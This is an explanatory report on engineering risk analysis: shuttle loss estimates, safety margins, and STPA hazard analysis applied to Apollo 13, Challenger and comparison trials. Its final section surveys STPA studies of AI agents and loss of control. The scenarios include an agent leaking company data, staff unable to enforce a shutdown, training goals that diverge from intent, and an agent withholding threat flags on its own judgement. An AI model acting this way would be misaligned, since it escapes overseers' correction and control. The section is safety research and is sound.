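1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no loss and of exactly one loss. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses is about one in a million. If *p* is 1 in 100, it is about 39 per cent. Feynman had data from only 25 flights, but even over those, the managers' figure implied a 1-in-4,000 chance of a loss.

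The flight record shows that the managers' figure was untenable, but it doesn't prove that the engineers were right. If the risk had been 1 in 30, the chance of two losses or fewer would still have been about 17 per cent. The risk also varied, because NASA changed the vehicle after each accident and some launches were more dangerous than others.

### A worked example for the O-rings

A count of losses cannot show how dangerous one particular launch was. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to its 1988 audit, shows how NASA could have estimated that for Challenger. The auditors used data from the earlier flights and the forecast joint temperature of 31°F. For each field joint, they estimated:

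- a 95 per cent chance that hot gas would erode the primary ring
- a 29 per cent chance that gas would then get past that ring, since this had happened with 7 of 24 eroded rings
- a 29 per cent chance that the gas would then erode the secondary ring, since this had happened in 2 of 7 cases

Multiplying these gives about 8 per cent per joint. The last step was the chance that an eroded secondary ring would fail, which the auditors left as an unknown because none had failed in flight. If that chance was one in four, their 90 per cent interval for a failure in at least one of the six field joints was 1 to 12 per cent.

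The auditors stressed that this was only an illustration. Like the 13 per cent estimate by Dalal and his colleagues, it was an extrapolation to colder conditions than on any earlier flight. The auditors had also picked this joint out of thousands of critical items because they knew it had failed. But even the bottom of their range was 1,000 times the managers' estimate for the whole vehicle.

They also showed why NASA needed numbers to rank its critical items. The ranking method NASA proposed in 1987 used labels such as "very unlikely", which could apparently mean 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in a million in another. In an example the auditors invented, a Criticality 1R item, which has a backup, was about 60 times as risky as a Criticality 1 item because it was much more likely to fail.

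### What the shuttle assessments left out

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list the main estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle crew on one flight:

| Date | Estimate | Method and scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement, by the consultancy J. H. Wiggins |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | The Wiggins approach reworked with more use of data, by R. K. Weatherwax |
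| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house PRA, covering launch, re-entry and landing, three orbiter systems and the propulsion elements |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, but without integrating the shuttle's elements |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full-scope PRAs, made after the Columbia accident |

The 1995 assessment left out most of the orbiter's systems and the time in orbit, when meteoroids and debris can hit the vehicle. The 1998 assessment gave the lowest risk of any PRA in the table. It lacked integration, so it was poorly suited to hazards that began on one element and damaged another, such as falling foam.

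The full-scope models covered equipment failures, leaks, debris, structural failures and human error. Managers came to use PRA in flight readiness reviews and in decisions during flights, according to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*.

Guarro (2014), in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*, gives a broader reason why the estimates are too optimistic. Analysts in the space industry usually estimate a launcher's "design reliability" by combining handbook failure rates for its parts. This leaves out mistakes in manufacture, in assembly and even in the design itself. Challenger's joint opened under pressure when its designers expected it to close, and handbook failure rates don't cover that kind of mistake. Engineers at NASA's Glenn Research Center also concluded that predictions for launch vehicles had been optimistic and that most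 root causes of failure were human.

### The risk in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the full-scope model to calculate what the risk had been at key points in the programme, given everything NASA had since learned. The calculated risk for the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, but by the end of the programme it had fallen by almost a factor of ten.

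It changed in steps, which NASA (2014) traces in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*:

| Change | Effect on the total risk |
|---|---|
| Booster redesign after Challenger | Down about 40 per cent |
| New insulation on the booster nose caps, after debris from one damaged Atlantis in 1988 | Down about 53 per cent |
| New gas for making the tank's foam, in the late 1990s | Up about 80 per cent |
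| Vent holes in the foam | Down by a factor of about 2.2 |
| Inspection in orbit, repair and crew rescue, after Columbia | Down about 35 per cent |

The nose caps are the most encouraging entry because engineers roughly halved the estimated risk by fixing the cause of damage on a flight that returned safely.

These figures are still model estimates. If the risk had been 1 in 12 per flight, NASA would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of completing 24 safe flights in a row, as it did before Challenger. Either NASA was lucky in those years or the model overstates the early risk.

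Benjamin and his colleagues then asked how much of this risk a careful PRA would have missed at the time. In the list of accident scenarios for the first flight, they replaced the values for booster failure and debris strikes during launch with the much lower values from the shuttle's last years. The total risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, so a PRA in 1981 would have missed about 70 per cent of the risk. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown, so the PRA would have missed about four-fifths of it. Before the 87th flight, the actual risk was about three times what a PRA would have shown.

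Nobody did such a PRA in 1981, so the 1 in 42 is a reconstruction. It probably exaggerates the gap, because the later values reflect repairs that NASA made after the accidents. An analyst who had consulted Ullian's rocket record would have given the boosters a much higher chance of failure and missed less of the risk.

### A margin for what analysts miss

Benjamin and his colleagues call the risk that the estimates missed "unknown or underappreciated". A risk is unknown if nobody has thought of the scenario, and underappreciated if people know of it but misjudge how likely or serious it is. Benjamin's group classes both shuttle accidents as underappreciated.

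NASA's handbook proposes a "safety performance margin" to allow for such risks. NASA sets a threshold, the highest total chance of a loss that it will tolerate when a system enters service, and divides it by a safety performance factor to get the limit for the calculated risk. If the threshold is 1 in 100 and the factor is five, the builder must show a calculated risk of no more than 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. The remaining 0.008 is the margin.

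The handbook suggests these factors:

| Factor | Typical conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Several launchers after 125 flights |
| About 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, familiar technology | Delta rocket, first 75 flights |
| About 3 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule level with safety | Atlas rocket, first 75 flights |
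| About 5 | Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least level with safety, new technology | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| About 10 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology far beyond experience | The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first 75 flights |

Benjamin and his colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere. Across 19 launch vehicle families, about 28 per cent of early launches failed, compared with about 7 per cent of all launches. In nuclear power, a 1975 study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, three accidents had melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate. The 1975 study had not properly covered the causes of two of these accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

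### Is the margin just another guess?

One objection is that nobody can measure an unrecognised risk. NASA concedes that including such risks involves some "arbitrariness", and says that its shuttle example illustrates a method and does not argue for particular values. The evidence from rockets is especially imprecise. Most of the launchers never had a PRA, so the analysts had to infer the launchers' known risk from the failure record, and other ways of counting early failures give significantly different results.

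Guarro doubts more generally that organisations can set meaningful numerical requirements for new vehicles. Realistic early estimates are very uncertain, and a margin does not remove that uncertainty. Flying enough missions to demonstrate a given reliability takes many years.

Benjamin and his colleagues reply that leaving out the margin is also a guess, because it assumes that unknown and underappreciated risks are small compared with known ones. The history they collected suggests otherwise. Engineers already hold reserves of mass, money and time against problems they cannot yet identify. NASA's outside safety panel likewise warned in its 2014 report that the actual risk of the Orion capsule and its rocket could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. This is a good argument for some margin, but it does not show that five is the right factor.

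Applying the factor also gives a poor estimate if the calculated risk is badly wrong. Five times the managers' 1 in 100,000 would have been 1 in 20,000, still far too low. NASA therefore limits the factors to systems whose calculated risk is consistent with full-scope PRAs of similar, well-tested systems. Choosing a factor also requires officials to judge whether schedule has the same priority as safety in their own programme, and few shuttle managers in 1985 would have said it did.

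NASA expects the margin to shrink as more flights reveal hidden risks. In the fitted curves, total risk halves after about 40 flights. Hamlin's results for the shuttle fit this pattern badly, because the risk stayed roughly level for 25 flights and fell only when engineers removed particular causes. A margin tied to the number of flights would have been shrinking in 1985, while O-ring damage was becoming more common.

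## How does STPA work, and does it find more than older methods?

A safety margin allows for hazards that analysts have missed, while Nancy Leveson's method, STPA, is meant to help find them. It is based on her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, people and machines have to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when their control fails, even if no part has broken.

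### From broken parts to failed control

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that traditional hazard analysis assumes a system's safety can be worked out from its parts. Analysts divide the system into parts, study how each could fail, and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same alone as they do together, and if they affect each other only in direct, known ways. Leveson and Thomas think these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines, but not for systems that depend heavily on software.

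One example is the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA probe. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the landing. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Every part did what its designers had specified, so an FMEA would not have listed this accident.

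According to slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, FMEA is suited to failures that make a system unreliable but not dangerous, and STPA to dangers that arise even when everything is working reliably. Where an unreliable part is also dangerous, engineers can use STPA, fault trees or several other methods.

Apollo 13's heater switches belong in the overlap. They failed, but only after engineers had connected them to a power supply they could not handle, and staff could have detected the failure with the instruments they had. Emptying the tank is therefore a good case for seeing what STPA adds.

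### The four steps, applied to Apollo 13's oxygen tank

STPA did not exist in 1970, so this reconstruction applies the handbook's steps to facts that investigators established after the accident. It covers only the command that turned on the tank's heaters at Kennedy Space Center on 27 March 1970.

The analyst first lists losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise having no more than about seven to ten hazards. Each should describe a condition of the whole system and not a broken part, because naming a part too early makes other causes easy to overlook. Turning a hazard round gives a safety constraint. For the tank, the list might be:

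- Loss: the crew dies, or NASA loses the spacecraft.
- Hazard: the inside of the oxygen tank gets hotter than its materials can withstand.
- Constraint: the inside of the tank must stay below that temperature.
- Constraint if the hazard occurs anyway: staff must detect the overheating and keep the tank from flying.

The last line matters because managers had two weeks between the heating and the launch in which to replace the tank.

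The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down stand for commands, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. Each controller, human or machine, also has a process model, which is the picture of the situation that it acts on. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model in March 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
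| Engineers in Houston | A test specification allowing 65 to 85 volts and 9 to 17 amperes, with no time limit | None required while the heaters were on | The switches protect the tank |
| Launch staff at Kennedy | Heaters on, heaters off | Temperature gauge; ammeter on the heater panel | The switches protect the tank, however long the heaters run |
| Thermostatic switch on each heater | Cut the current at about 80°F (27°C) | Temperature at the switch | None beyond the 80°F threshold |

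One gap is visible already. Houston set the limits for heating, but nobody had to tell Houston how long the heating lasted.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| Type of unsafe control action | The "heaters on" command |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | Causes no overheating, so it is not unsafe for this hazard |
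| Giving it | Staff turn on the heaters at 65 volts when the switches cannot interrupt that current |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff turn on the heaters before anyone has tested whether the switches open under load |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | Staff keep the heaters on after the tank has passed 80°F |

The fourth row, heating that continued too long, describes what happened. Its wording follows the handbook's rule that an entry must give the true state of the system, not what somebody thought it was. The mistaken belief that the switches had opened is a cause, so it belongs in the next step.

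An analyst in 1970 might have left the fourth row out because the switches were meant to cut the current. But Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so an unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. In their main example, the computer's failure to brake an aircraft on landing stays on the list even though the pilots have separate manual brakes. This rule could have made a difference at Kennedy, where confidence in long heating depended on one safeguard.

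The fourth step explains how each problem could arise. These loss scenarios come in two kinds. In one, something leads a controller to give an unsafe command, and often the cause is a process model that doesn't match reality. The handbook's aircraft supplies an example: wheel-speed sensors can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the braking computer treats the aircraft as stationary and doesn't brake. In the other kind, the controller gives the right command and the equipment does not carry it out. The tank has one of each:

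1. Staff leave the heaters on because they think the switches have cut the current. The temperature gauge has reached the top of its scale and cannot show how hot the tank is. The ammeter shows that current is still flowing, but nobody reads it.
2. A switch starts to open at 80°F, but the current arcs across the gap and welds the contacts together.

The first scenario leads to a requirement that staff read the ammeter at set intervals whenever the heaters are on. If current is flowing when the tank is above 80°F, they must cut the power and treat the tank as damaged until tests show otherwise. The second scenario adds a test in which each switch must open while carrying the heater current at 65 volts. The ammeter rule is more robust because it works no matter why a switch is stuck.

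### What the analyst would have had to know

An analyst could have written "heaters on too long" knowing only that the heaters could overheat the tank, that the switches should open at about 80°F, and that staff could leave the power on. None of this was obscure. The first scenario also required knowing where the temperature gauge's scale ended and that the panel had an ammeter, which people at Kennedy knew or could easily check.

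The second scenario was harder. STPA's list of possible causes includes equipment that receives a command and does not respond, so an analyst would have had a reason to consider a stuck switch. But the list doesn't cover why a switch might stick, so someone has to compare the supply voltage with the switch's rating and know what an arc can do to the switch.

The analyst would also have needed to know that heat could ruin the wiring inside the tank. The control structure would not have helped with this because, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, it does not usually capture purely physical relationships such as how close together components are or how fire spreads. For the same reason, it would not have shown that the two oxygen tanks shared a shelf.

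Timing would also have been a problem, because staff improvised the long heating. An analyst would have had to examine every possible use of the heater command beforehand, or someone would have had to reopen the analysis within hours.

Older methods could have led to the same switch. An FMEA could have listed a switch that sticks closed, and a fault tree under "tank overheats" would have combined "heaters on" with "switch stays closed". But neither method routinely covers what operators would think was happening or which instrument could show the mistake, so both could have missed the simplest remedy, reading the ammeter. Working back from the accident still makes STPA look better than it is, because the analyst goes straight to the one command that mattered. In 1970, that command would have been one of a great many entries.

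### Applying the method to NASA's decisions

Managers' decisions were central to both shuttle accidents, and STAMP uses the same kind of diagram for organisations as for machines, with a launch approval as a command and an engineer's report as feedback. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) includes a section on using STPA to analyse risk in organisations.

Her group had already tried something similar on NASA. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), Dulac, Leveson and colleagues modelled the agency's safety culture using system dynamics, which simulates how quantities raise or lower one another over time. They used the model to examine the causes of the Columbia accident and to analyse the risks of the Independent Technical Authority, a new NASA structure of the kind the Columbia board had recommended.

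Later events are a poor test of that analysis. The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but it had a 70 to 78 per cent chance of doing so at the risk NASA's full-scope models estimated, between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90 per flight. NASA had also added inspection and repair in orbit, so nobody can isolate the effect of the new authority. The 2026 findings on Boeing's Starliner capsule suggest that the underlying problem persisted after the reform, since a NASA programme had again accepted more risk to reach its goals. But they concern a different programme nearly 20 years later, so they neither confirm nor refute what the 2005 model implied for the shuttle.

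*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Slater and Pomeroy, 2024) combines STPA with Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). A FRAM model describes a system as a set of functions, or things that people and machines do. Each function has six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, time and control. The analyst looks for ways ordinary variations in several functions could reinforce one another, even if none of them counts as a failure.

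Slater and Pomeroy's model had seven functions, from funding pressure in Washington to the launch team at Kennedy. They then used STPA to find faults in four control loops:

- Those who oversaw and funded the programme enforced a strict schedule without allowing for safety margins.
- Programme managers played down the engineers' concerns.
- The reporting process delayed and diluted those concerns on their way up.
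- Programme managers had no adequate way of telling the people above them about practical limits.

This agrees with much of what the Rogers Commission found, but it is less specific than the handbook requires. An unsafe control action should name a command and the context that makes it dangerous. A stricter entry would be "Marshall's managers approve a launch when the booster joints are colder than on any earlier flight". An engineer could have written that by June 1985, when Thiokol reported how slowly cold O-rings recovered their shape. One of the handbook's standard causes, that a controller receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it, also closely fits the evening before the launch.

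The study is weak evidence that STPA would have stopped the launch, because Slater and Pomeroy already knew what had happened. It also contains slips, such as placing Thiokol's plant in Idaho instead of Utah. Slater and Pomeroy describe the exchange between Marshall and Thiokol as the kind of direct dealing that routinely happens between client and contractor. If so, a diagram of the control loops does not explain why this exchange ended in disaster and others did not.

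### Trials against fault trees and FMEA

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all of the many comparisons with older methods, analysts using STPA found every cause that the others did, and many more. In some cases, they write, analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

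Hiding the accident from the analysts is a particularly good trial design because it removes hindsight and fixes the right answer in advance. But the handbook gives no sample sizes or results for these trials and refers readers to workshop presentations. Its two authors, both from MIT, also developed the method, so the two comparisons with published details deserve more weight.

The first comparison took place in spaceflight. In *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues studied the HTV, an uncrewed Japanese craft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. The team came from MIT, the Japanese space agency JAXA and the company Japan Manned Space Systems. JAXA had already analysed the HTV with fault trees, so the team could compare the results of the two methods.

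The team analysed the capture phase. The HTV stopped 10 metres below the station, and the crew switched off its thrusters so that it would not push against the station's robot arm. The crew then had 99 seconds to grab it. If they took longer, or if the craft drifted out of position, they had to reactivate it so that it could move away from the station. The team identified eight kinds of hazardous control behaviour in this phase and examined one in detail, in which the craft drifts away and the crew reactivate it too late or not at all.

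| | Causes in both analyses | Causes only in the STPA analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 9 |
| Examples | Component failures on the station or the HTV; a physical disturbance | Crew mistakes; a delayed command; wrong or missing position data; wrong advice from the ground |

In one of the extra scenarios, a frozen monitor would keep showing the craft in the right place after it had drifted away, so the crew would reactivate it too late. The fault tree consisted mostly of chance events such as component failures, and this scenario did not fit in it.

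The result is clear, but it rests on one of eight behaviours, and Leveson was on the team. The totals also depend on how finely people divide the causes. Several of the nine causes are standard headings from STPA's checklist, such as missing feedback and incorrect feedback, repeated for different items of data. More importantly, the team reported that the HTV's design and operating rules already dealt with the additional causes, but wrote in their conclusion that they still needed to confirm this. The fault tree was therefore an incomplete record of the dangers, but nobody showed that the spacecraft was unsafe as a result.

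In a fuller journal version, *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues (2014) again reported that STPA had covered every scenario in the fault tree and added more. In *Comprehensive Safety Design for Time-critical HTV-X Automated Docking Operations*, Tsujita, Kozawa and colleagues (2023) adopted STPA for a docking demonstration of the HTV's successor because two complex systems would have to work together. Their choice suggests that practitioners find STPA useful, but it doesn't show what they would have missed with another method.

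The second comparison was a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. The methods were rotated so that one group applied each method to each system. The students had to write safety requirements for the software. They had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each task.

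| Average of three group reports | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements found ("recall") | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found ("coverage") | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA scored significantly higher on effectiveness than FMEA (*p* = 0.021) and fault tree analysis (*p* = 0.001). But the evidence is weaker than a sample of 21 suggests, because each group wrote one joint report per task, leaving nine reports to compare, three for each method.

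The "recall" figures also measure how much each group wrote, not what share of the real dangers it found, because nobody had an independent list of the correct requirements. The three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent, which would happen if the researchers had added the three groups' lists together and ignored overlaps. The gap between STPA and FMEA on types of requirement, which is closer to what matters here, was only 7 percentage points.

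The design also favoured STPA in some ways. The students looked only for software requirements, which the older methods are weak at finding. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted those requirements into types partly with Leveson's own classification of control flaws. They did not invent STPA, but they had been applying it to car systems since 2013, and a student building software for STPA took part in their pilot study.

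The two comparisons make it likely that analysts using STPA write down more causes involving people, software and feedback than analysts using fault trees or FMEA. Neither comparison tested whether the extra findings prevent accidents. Two small comparisons also do not establish the handbook's stronger claim that STPA covers everything the older methods would have found, and the experiment did not count how many of the FMEA groups' requirements the STPA groups missed.

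### No probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely a loss is, which Leveson and Thomas regard as deliberate. They argue that probabilities suit events that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and people do not follow one. They also cite aircraft batteries whose maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

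The shuttle managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 supports the case against estimating probabilities, but one bad estimate doesn't show that all estimates are bad. Someone with limited money still has to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to, which is possible because every entry traces back to a loss. But this ranks them by severity alone, which has the same weakness as the shuttle's criticality grades.

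Engineers can instead add likelihood from another source. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, did this for a self-driving vehicle project at Continental, a German car-parts company. They used STPA to identify hazards, then rated each one under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. These ratings are broad classes, not probabilities, but they give engineers a starting point.

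### Different analysts, different diagrams

An analyst can only examine commands that are on the diagram, and two analysts may draw it differently. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA to AI coding agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They concede that other people using the same sources would plausibly have found a different set of hazards. They see this as normal for qualitative methods, which they say are meant to make an analyst's judgements open to checking rather than remove them.

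The Continental project shows how much STPA practice can vary. The team listed 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. The handbook, published a year later, recommends ten hazards at most. One of the 176 hazards was that the vehicle lost steering control because it had received the wrong torque value. By the handbook's rules, this entry wrongly combines a hazard with its cause.

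Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes in the diagram usually do little harm. An analyst who draws a command as feedback will not consider it in the third step, but will come to the same problem in the fourth, when asking what happens if the feedback is missing or late. This is a good answer for an arrow with the wrong label, but it does not cover a controller or command that is missing from the diagram.

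Their claim that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete" has the same limit. It covers the ways a listed command can be unsafe, not whether the list of commands is complete. The types have also changed. In the first HTV study, the fourth type covered only a command that stopped too soon. An analyst using that version on Apollo 13 would have had no direct prompt to consider heating that went on too long, and could have found it only by listing "heaters off" as a separate command and considering what would happen if it came too late.

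The fourth step probably depends on experience more than the others do, because the analyst has to invent the scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure meant to help beginners who get stuck, give scenarios a fixed structure like that of unsafe control actions, and let reviewers look for gaps. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, and the fact that he saw a need for this procedure suggests the original guidance gave beginners too little help.

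### Time and cost

In the Stuttgart experiment, STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees. The STPA groups used 116 of their 120 minutes on average, so the time limit may have cut their work short. They also produced more, writing about a tenth more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. The students found STPA's diagrams and tables harder to draw than those of the other two methods.

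These results do not directly contradict the handbook's claim that STPA takes fewer resources, because they come from beginners on small tasks. Leveson and Thomas also expect a saving from starting earlier. An FMEA needs a design, whereas an engineer can start STPA from a rough concept and correct a flaw before anyone has built it. That saving is plausible, but the published comparisons do not measure it. Ishimatsu and colleagues wrote that they could compare the resources the two methods required, but they gave no figures, and they were analysing a spacecraft that had already flown.

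## How has STPA been applied to AI systems?

Researchers first applied STPA to machine learning mostly in vehicles, ships and robots. Since 2025 they have also applied it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and especially to AI agents that carry out tasks inside the companies that build them. The steps are the same as for an oxygen tank, but a trained model now fills a role in the control structure that a person or a conventional program used to fill.

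### What changes when the controller is a trained model

Every controller in STPA acts on a process model, its picture of what it controls. An analyst can ask a launch engineer what they expect a switch to do, or read a landing program's requirements, but a trained AI model has no such document. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as the understanding it gained in training. Researchers can read out only parts of that understanding, so analysts have to infer the rest from how the AI behaves in tests.

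The people who oversee a model have process models too, and Barrett and colleagues list several ways these can be wrong. Overseers may think a model pursues the goal its designers intended, when training rewarded something slightly different and the tests did not reveal the difference. They may also misjudge what the model can do, or miss that it performs worse once conditions no longer resemble its training data.

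Behaviour can also change while the diagram stays the same, as when a company replaces a model that acts as a controller with the next version. Carlucci and colleagues call this a "model swap discontinuity", because the safeguards still suit the previous version. They found it with FRAM, which looks for ordinary variations that reinforce one another, rather than with STPA. FRAM assumes that technology varies little, and they had to drop that assumption for AI agents.

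*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports related problems in tools that use a language model to help write hazard analyses. Its STPA treated the model, the checking software and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it found included a model call that nobody logged, two documents that came from different model versions without anyone noticing, and governing rules that changed between runs.

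Researchers disagree about how much STPA has to change. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that STPA's steps fit engineered components well but need reinterpreting for a trained policy, the learned rule by which a model chooses its actions. Carlucci and colleagues report that they could use standard STPA. The two groups probably disagree because they are asking different questions. Analysts can use standard STPA to examine what happens if an agent writes harmful code, because they can treat the agent as one box that gives a command. Explaining why the agent wrote that code may require examining its training.

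### Extending the analysis to training

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers, selected from 144, that combined STPA with machine learning. Self-driving road vehicles were the most common subject. In 17 papers, the researchers had modified STPA or combined it with another method. Only two papers modelled how developers had built the system as well as how it operated, and none of the 31 looked inside the trained model.

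Qi and colleagues think this matters more for machine learning than for traditional systems, where information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the cause. Apollo 13 is a counterexample to their claim about traditional systems, since its faulty heater switches traced back to a specification that North American had changed five years earlier. But they are right that this matters more for machine learning, since a model's training data or training goal can cause it to fail, and watching the model in use may not reveal either.

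Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds each stage of development, from preparing data to deployment, to the control structure as part of a control loop in which developers give commands and receive results. It also divides the trained model into its layers.

DeepSTPA has been applied to an automatic emergency braking system that learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Developers write the reward function that sets those rewards, so DeepSTPA counts it as a command. One unsafe control action is an incomplete reward function. As a hypothetical example, developers might penalise collisions but forget to penalise needless braking. The trained car might then brake hard on an empty road and be hit from behind. An analysis of the car alone would list the wrong braking signal but not the incomplete reward function that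 caused it.

The entries for the layers are less convincing. One is that a filter is too large or moves in steps that are too long, so it extracts too little information. That is a design flaw, and STPA's four types of unsafe control action add little to that description. The resulting safety requirements include standard techniques, such as varying the training data and replaying past experience during training. None of the requirements sets a checkable level of braking performance.

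Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with another team's earlier STPA of emergency braking. In their ratings, DeepSTPA finds hazards and causes "comprehensively" and the older analysis does so "partially". They also rated DeepSTPA high on time, cost and difficulty. The evidence is thin, because they assigned the ratings themselves and gave no counts. The earlier analysis also used a minimal loop of sensors, controller and actuators, and a bigger diagram will always contain more commands. Qi and colleagues gave five unsafe control actions as examples and said a fuller list of causes would need experts in reinforcement learning.

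### Analyses of AI agents and loss of control

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed a language-model agent that helps with research inside an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a similar case, a coding agent at a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. Barrett and colleagues studied loss of control more generally, meaning that people can no longer keep a system that contains AI within safe limits. In their invented worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages.

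| Study | System | Boundary | Control structure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Emergency braking in a car | The braking system and its development | Developers, stages of development, layers of the model, sensors and actuators | Five unsafe control actions, as examples |
| Mylius | Research agent in an AI company | The company; the internet is outside | Staff, software and several AI models | 18 hazards; four unsafe control actions traced to causes |
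| Barrett and colleagues | Agent that flags bomb threats | One control loop, during operation only | Human controllers, the monitoring system with its agent, and channels for commands and feedback | Four unsafe control actions; 13 loss scenarios |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Coding agent in an AI company | The company | Safety and security staff, software engineers, the agent, and the codebase they control | 22 unsafe control actions; about 250 loss scenarios, grouped into 35 types |

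The studies produced their scenarios in different ways, so their totals are not a ranking. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft several scenarios for every unsafe control action, found the result far too detailed, and used another instance of the model to group the scenarios. Barrett and colleagues wrote theirs by working around a single control loop.

Mylius started from a scenario that other researchers had published and assumed that somebody had already drawn up the list of hazards. From the 18 hazards, Mylius selected one, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, and looked for the causes of four unsafe control actions that could lead to it. The causes were of several kinds:

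- human, such as a mistaken belief about how reliable a reviewer's judgement is
- organisational, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown against research managers
- operational, such as pressure to finish research that conflicts with security procedures
- technical, such as a software bug that stops a safeguard from working
- feedback, such as the lack of any check that the safeguard worked

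The organisational and operational causes come from the same loss scenario, in which staff detect a problem but delay the shutdown because they believe they can safely finish an urgent task under closer supervision. No component fails in this scenario, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. That is plausible, but the study did not compare STPA with an unstructured analysis. The closest comparison was with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, which Mylius acknowledges was never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

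Barrett and colleagues offer a table of prompts to help analysts think of loss scenarios. Each row links a hazard and a command to a possible cause, and the cause to a property of AI, such as its speed or how hard it is to understand. Engineers analysing a particular system can read the table from effect to cause, while policymakers can read it from cause to effect to see what a property of AI might lead to.

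In one scenario from the chat example, an agent that developers trained to value privacy does not flag some threats because doing so would identify the people involved. In another, the agent has learned to recognise threats by patterns that work better than the terms its overseers chose. The overseers notice that it is ignoring their terms and correct it, which makes the system less safe. An analyst who assumed that the danger always lay in the agent's disobedience would miss this scenario. Barrett and colleagues found their table easy to use, but they tested it only on their own invented case.

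### What the boundaries leave out

Mylius covered only the period after deployment, leaving out how the company had developed and tested its safeguards, and recommended a trial on a real system with information from its developers. Barrett and colleagues left out managers and regulators above the human controllers, groups of interacting AI agents, hostile people, and systems in which an AI is itself the controller. They also did not fully address AI that improves itself.

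They leave open whether the method could apply to an AI far more capable than people. Even if nobody can build an effective control structure for such a system, they argue, trying to diagram one could help designers see that the system is uncontrollable and should not exist. That would be valuable, but it depends on the diagram exposing the problem, and a company can draw an arrow labelled "shut down" whether or not the command would work.

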